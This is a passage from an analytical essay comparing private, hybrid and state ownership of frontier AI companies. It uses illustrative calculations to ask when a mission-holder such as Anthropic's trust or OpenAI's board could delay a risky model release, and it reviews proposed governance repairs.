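The exact threshold for e, the chance that the mission-holder prevails, is 18.2%, so a mission-holder that would lose four fights out of five could still get its delay. But to prevail, it has to learn of the danger in time, win the argument on the board, and keep the staff from leaving or ignoring the decision. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 50% and 60%, which is fairly hopeful, e is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18%, just below the threshold.

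The answer changes a great deal with the figures:

| Cost of the delay | Cut in the risk (percentage points) | Benefit to the company | Benefit to outsiders | w × e needed | e needed if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1 | $1 billion | $99 billion | 0.09 | 18% |
| $2 billion | 0.1 | $1 billion | $99 billion | 0.01 | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.1 | $1 billion | $99 billion | 0.49 | 99% |
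| $10 billion | 0.02 | $0.2 billion | $19.8 billion | 0.49 | 99% |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | $0.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 1 | Impossible |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion | $990 billion | 0 | 0% |

If the delay cuts the risk by a full percentage point, even a selfish owner has reason to wait, because the reduction in expected loss on its own $1 trillion covers the cost. If the delay cuts the risk by less than 0.01 points, it isn't worth $10 billion to anyone. Ownership can change the decision only between those two figures, but one is a hundred times the other, and developers will rarely be able to tell from test results where in that range the reduction for a given model falls.

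The $50 billion row understates the difficulty, because e probably falls as the cost of a delay rises. Investors and staff resist a delay more when they have more to lose from it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

The calculation also depends on the two sides compromising. If they fight instead, a mission-holder with a w of 0.5 always wants this delay and gets it 18% of the time. The delay is worth $90 billion to the world after its cost, so the hybrid produces an average benefit of about $16 billion. Raising w further would make no difference, because the mission-holder already wants to wait, but each extra percentage point of e would add $900 million.

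A hybrid that wastes money could lose all of this gain. Suppose weaker discipline costs the company an extra $2 billion a year, and a decision like this one comes up once in ten years. The hybrid then wastes $20 billion to gain $16 billion, and it is worth having only if e exceeds 22%. If it wastes nothing, any e above zero makes it better than a profit-seeking owner, who never delays. A weak guardian is therefore better than none, as long as it costs little and does no damage. This is a good argument for hybrids, and their defenders could make it more often.

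### Why the mission-holder might lose

The scholarly case that e is low starts with a theory of how companies lose their principles, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift". Suppose a thousand people own Larch, and a buyer who plans to end its safety tests offers each of them $2,000 more than their shares are worth. Many might refuse if the decision were theirs alone, but one vote in a thousand almost never decides the outcome, so each can take the money without feeling responsible for the harm. Directors who foresee such an offer may end the tests themselves to keep their jobs.

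Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or installing a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against shareholders when the threat came from staff and large suppliers, whom both companies paid partly in stock. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving.

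The chapter uses this idea to explain why OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him in 2023. Staff were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that eventually valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing the shares at zero. Microsoft had leverage through both its investment and its servers. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without access to those servers. The chapter also suggests that, with no shareholders to talk to, the board may have misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react.

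This account fits November 2023 well, but it is less convincing as a prediction. In this account, staff with valuable shares push for profit, yet by late 2026 many employees of both companies doubted that their strongest models were safe to release, and some wanted training to stop. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms even though it paid its staff in stock. Owning stock gives people a reason to hurry, but other reasons can outweigh it. The theory is most useful for decisions in which staff see no danger themselves and have to trust the mission-holder that it exists.

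Shareholders may also be a bigger threat than the chapter acknowledged, since it was about private companies and Anthropic has now listed its shares. Hwang and Lund describe the case of Danone, the French yogurt maker, which had a legal status much like a public benefit corporation's. Its bylaws limited any shareholder to 6% of the votes, and long-term holders had double votes. A hedge fund with a small stake still campaigned against its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, saying he had struck the wrong balance between returns and sustainability, and he left in 2021. Anthropic's founders are much safer than Faber was, because they control the general vote, but unhappy investors can still lower the share price by selling.

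Hwang and Lund defend hybrids in general but doubt that Anthropic's structure will protect its mission when the mission conflicts with investors' interests. They note that a supermajority of stockholders can rewrite the trust's rules, and that large investors such as Amazon and Google have influence. In their theory, a purpose can replace shareholders' supervision only if people believe in it, and a company can show its sincerity by giving up profit.

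The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) soon after Altman's return. He accepted that good corporate governance could help for a while, but wrote that it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda). He argued that by the time an AI system had become uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down.

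His conclusion needs more support than the weakness of corporate boards, because a government that learned of the danger at the same moment as a board would also be too late. The conclusion follows if a government can act earlier by requiring tests at every company before training or release, since a board can require them only at its own company.

### Guardians who win and get it wrong

A high e is dangerous if the mission-holder has poor judgment. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call the people who guard such missions "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them or pay them for doing well. A company can tie a manager's bonus to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Critics usually say that guardians will therefore do too little, but Fried and Reiter also fear that they will do too much, as at Ben & Jerry's.

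In the illustrative figures, a correct warning is worth $100 billion. If each delay costs $10 billion and a mission-holder always gets its way, its warnings break even when one in ten is correct, so false alarms alone aren't a strong objection.

Interventions that backfire are more serious. Suppose a dispute can drive engineers to a careless rival, raising the risk by as much as a successful delay would lower it. If every intervention either works or backfires, the mission-holder has to succeed at least 55% of the time for intervening to be worthwhile. Firing a chief executive might well fall below that threshold, but a short delay with published reasons is much less likely to.

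Fried and Reiter's evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, because only two companies have had guardians whom investors couldn't remove. They leave out the companies that Danish foundations control. They argue that the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey have missions that match investors' interests, so severe conflict doesn't arise, and that Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no outside investors. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the foundations' good record less reassuring for AI companies. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

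Fried told Gioino that he expects the guardians of Anthropic's trust to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, because a large enough majority of investors can end the trust. He and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". It should prevent some foolish interventions, but it could also prevent justified ones that are expensive. In the example, investors would lose $10 billion from the delay whether or not the danger was real. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

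They also say they don't know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's guardians are so hard to remove. They expect few founders to choose such a structure again. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of OpenAI's former leaders, started AI companies without one. Fried also told Gioino that needing the guardians' agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, though the guardians are there partly to slow dangerous releases.

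### Private, hybrid and state owners compared

A fair comparison has to include actual state ownership. Supporters and critics both judge hybrids against an ideal public owner who would take every harm into account, and real states fall short of that ideal too.

| | Private owner | Hybrid | State owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Sells shares and borrows | The same, if investors accept less control | Taxes and public borrowing, if the legislature agrees |
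| Cost control | Strong where shareholders can replace managers | Weaker, though rivals and the share price still exert pressure | Weak where the treasury covers losses |
| Harms counted | Those that cost the company money | Those, plus others at the mission-holder's weight | Mainly harms to citizens |
| Power to stop a release | Complete, with little reason to use it | Depends on information, votes and staff | Complete in law, but depends on officials and staff |
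| Disclosure | Mostly financial, and little before a listing | The same, plus whatever the charter or a regulator requires | Public audits and legislative questions, except where officials invoke secrecy |
| Answerability to the public | Through general law | Through general law and, at OpenAI, two attorneys general | Through elections |

A state could afford to train frontier models, but it would be a major commitment. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, more than NASA's yearly budget. A legislature would have to approve that sum every year, and schools and pensions would compete for the same money. Costs might also be harder to control. California's public hospitals could expect the treasury to cover their losses, and a lab with the same expectation would have little reason to economise.

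The state's great advantage should be that it counts harm to people outside the company, though how much it counts depends on where they live. In the example, suppose a government owns the company, pays the $10 billion cost of delay, and cares only about its own citizens. It will delay only if they would suffer at least a tenth of the harm. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. If the harm were spread by population, American citizens' share of the $100 billion benefit from delay would be $4 billion, and such a government would release the model. If it were spread by output, their share would be $25 billion, and the government would wait.

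Military rivalry could make a government hurry in either case. A state that fears another state's AI may view delay much as Ben does when his rival is reckless. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that part of a government may want fewer restrictions on a model than the model's private developer does.

A minister can stop a state lab without asking investors, but the order still has to reach the right people in time. In January 1986, engineers at a contractor advised NASA not to launch the shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA officials objected, the contractor's managers withdrew the advice, and the launch killed all seven crew members. Although NASA had no shareholders, it had a schedule to keep and a reputation to protect. A state AI lab could also lose its engineers to private rivals, as OpenAI nearly did in 2023, unless the state owned those rivals too.

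Disclosure varies even more. A presidential commission published its findings on the *Challenger* disaster within five months, and no one outside OpenAI has had as full an account of the events of November 2023. But a government can classify a lab's test results, particularly if the armed forces use its models. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl power station, and its engineers saw a dangerous flaw in that type of reactor in 1983, but the public learned of it only after the 1986 explosion.

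Private companies aren't much better at disclosure. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it's "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure. Hybrids have the same problem, whatever their mission, unless someone makes them publish more, as the attorneys general did to a limited extent with OpenAI.

Elections make a state owner more answerable to the public than a private company or a hybrid, although a voter has to choose one candidate to handle taxes, schools, wars and AI together, and can't vote on next week's release. The public can remove a government that conceals or causes a disaster, but it can't remove Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors. In its accountability to the public, a hybrid is therefore much closer to a private company than to a state, and the critics' third step is largely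 right.

Hybrids have so far kept most of a private owner's strengths on money and cost control, so the critics' claim that they lose both private and public strengths isn't well supported. It is uncertain which public strengths they have gained, because that depends on e, which nobody has measured.

### Repairs that would give the mission-holder more weight

Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", according to the summary of an article by Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026). Most proposals for such machinery would raise either w or one of the three chances that make up e. The table starts from the earlier example, in which w × e is 0.09 and the company narrowly decides to release. The size of each change is again illustrative.

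| Repair | Assumed change | New w × e |
|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement rights | w rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.13 |
| A state-held veto share | The chance of winning the dispute rises from 50% to 80% | 0.14 |
| Independent funding for the mission-holder | The chance of learning of the danger in time rises from 60% to 90% | 0.14 |
| Published agreements and decisions | The chance that staff cooperate rises from 60% to 70% | 0.11 |

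Each repair is enough to produce the delay, but only because the starting case was so close. The repairs differ more in how they could fail.

Public enforcement rights would let someone outside the company sue a mission-holder who neglects the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that Anthropic's stockholders, who can enforce the trust agreement, might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably won't sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable. The law already requires a trust of this kind to have an enforcer, so Anthropic could also name a public official to that role. Trustees who might have to defend their inaction in court would probably give more weight to harm to people outside the company.

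Lawsuits are slow, though, and a judge is unlikely to rule before a model is released. Hwang and Lund note that attorneys general usually lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits closely. Letting anyone sue would solve that problem, but competitors could then use lawsuits to obstruct the company. The best arrangement would give a public body with its own budget the right to sue and the power to demand documents beforehand.

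The law professor Emilie Aguirre has proposed raising w another way, by requiring large or listed benefit corporations to put representatives of affected groups on their boards. Hwang and Lund prefer to leave this to each company, because a purpose imposed by law is less convincing. They also doubt that even a majority of such directors could withstand coordinated pressure from shareholders. If they are right, the proposal would raise w on the board but have little effect on e.

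**A state-held veto share** would let a government block certain decisions but give it no claim on profits. The United States took such a share in U.S. Steel in 2025. In an AI company, it would answer the critics' complaint that none of the power shareholders lose passes to a minister. Investors couldn't outvote it, and it would cost the state almost nothing compared with buying the company.

The minister would apply her own w, the weight given to outside harm. If the decision depends on her and her w is only 0.2, the product falls to 0.06 and the company releases the model. She might also use the veto to bargain for something else. A government that wanted Claude without limits on military use could delay a release until Anthropic agreed to remove them. A legislature could reduce this danger by confining the veto to safety and requiring the minister to publish her reasons, but she could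 easily cite military secrecy to avoid publishing them.

**Independent funding** would pay for the mission-holder's own testers, so that it didn't have to rely on executives for information. A $2 billion endowment earning 4% would provide $80 million a year. About 3% of the stock in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would have been enough to fund that endowment at the offer price. The endowment would need to sell the stock, because otherwise a delay would cut the testers' budget. The testers would also need a right of access to unreleased models, because the company could otherwise refuse to share information about them.

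This repair has fewer drawbacks than the others. It creates no new veto and doesn't depend on a court or a minister. Better information should also lead to fewer mistaken interventions, which answers part of Fried and Reiter's objection. However, the repair can't help a mission-holder that knows about a danger but doesn't have the votes.

**Published agreements** would tell staff and investors, before they join or invest, what the mission-holder can do. People who joined a company knowing that its trustees could delay a model would have less reason to revolt if the trustees did so. Anthropic has published its trust agreement, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives its safety committee power over releases. If a published agreement shows that investors can easily dismiss the trustees, however, executives will take them less seriously.

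Disclosing decisions would help more than disclosing rules. A mission-holder that released its test results, with dangerous details removed, might avoid a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI. The public could also start to estimate e if companies had to report how often the mission-holder objected and what happened next.

### Changing what staff and investors stand to gain

Other proposals would financially reward caution among people who would otherwise resist it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. Suppose an engineer at the $1 trillion company has $5 million of stock. A delay that lowers the company's value by 1% would cost her $50,000. If a $100,000 bonus depended on completing the tests, she would gain money by waiting, and staff would be more likely to cooperate.

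The chapter recognises two problems. First, someone has to judge whether the company met its goals, and the chapter cites research in which executives nearly always met the social and environmental targets in their pay plans. It suggests an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust. Second, such bonuses usually cover about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear, and few people would accept pay delayed that long. Paying for completed tests reduces the delay, because people can check them now, but it rewards the company for doing tests and not for choosing hard ones.

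Special debt, such as a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, could do the same for investors. Suppose the company in the example had sold $9 billion of these bonds and would have to repay them if it released the model before finishing the tests. Waiting would save investors $9 billion in repayments and $1 billion of risk to the company, which together equal the cost of the delay. A profit-seeking owner would then be willing to wait even if w × e were zero.

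People who buy such a bond are in effect offering the company a gift of $9 billion. Buyers of another version give up less, because it pays low interest and turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake. The chapter described a shortage of willing buyers as the main obstacle, partly because private companies can't sell to ordinary savers. Anthropic's listing has weakened that obstacle, but frontier AI companies need far more money than social investors have usually provided.

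### What a single company can't repair

None of these proposals deals well with rivals. Fried and Reiter warn that hybrids at one or two companies will do society little good, because companies without guardians will rush to take the profits the others give up. If there is an 80% chance that a competitor would release an equally dangerous model during the delay, waiting cuts the risk by only 0.02 points, and w × e has to reach 0.49. All four repairs in the table, adopted together, would raise w × e only to 0.35.

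A rule requiring every developer to finish the same tests would restore the full benefit of waiting and bring the threshold back down to 0.09. It could also keep the hybrid from losing customers to less careful rivals, which would reduce the revenue it loses by waiting. This is the best reason to accept Tallarita's view that governments have to regulate AI safety regardless of who owns the companies. The rule would also need to cover foreign developers, or they would create the same problem.

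A mission-holder would still be useful under regulation. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, and that guardians inside a company could therefore help. A rule can require a test that experts already know how to run, but when a model passes every required test and then does something unexpected, someone inside the company has to decide whether to wait.
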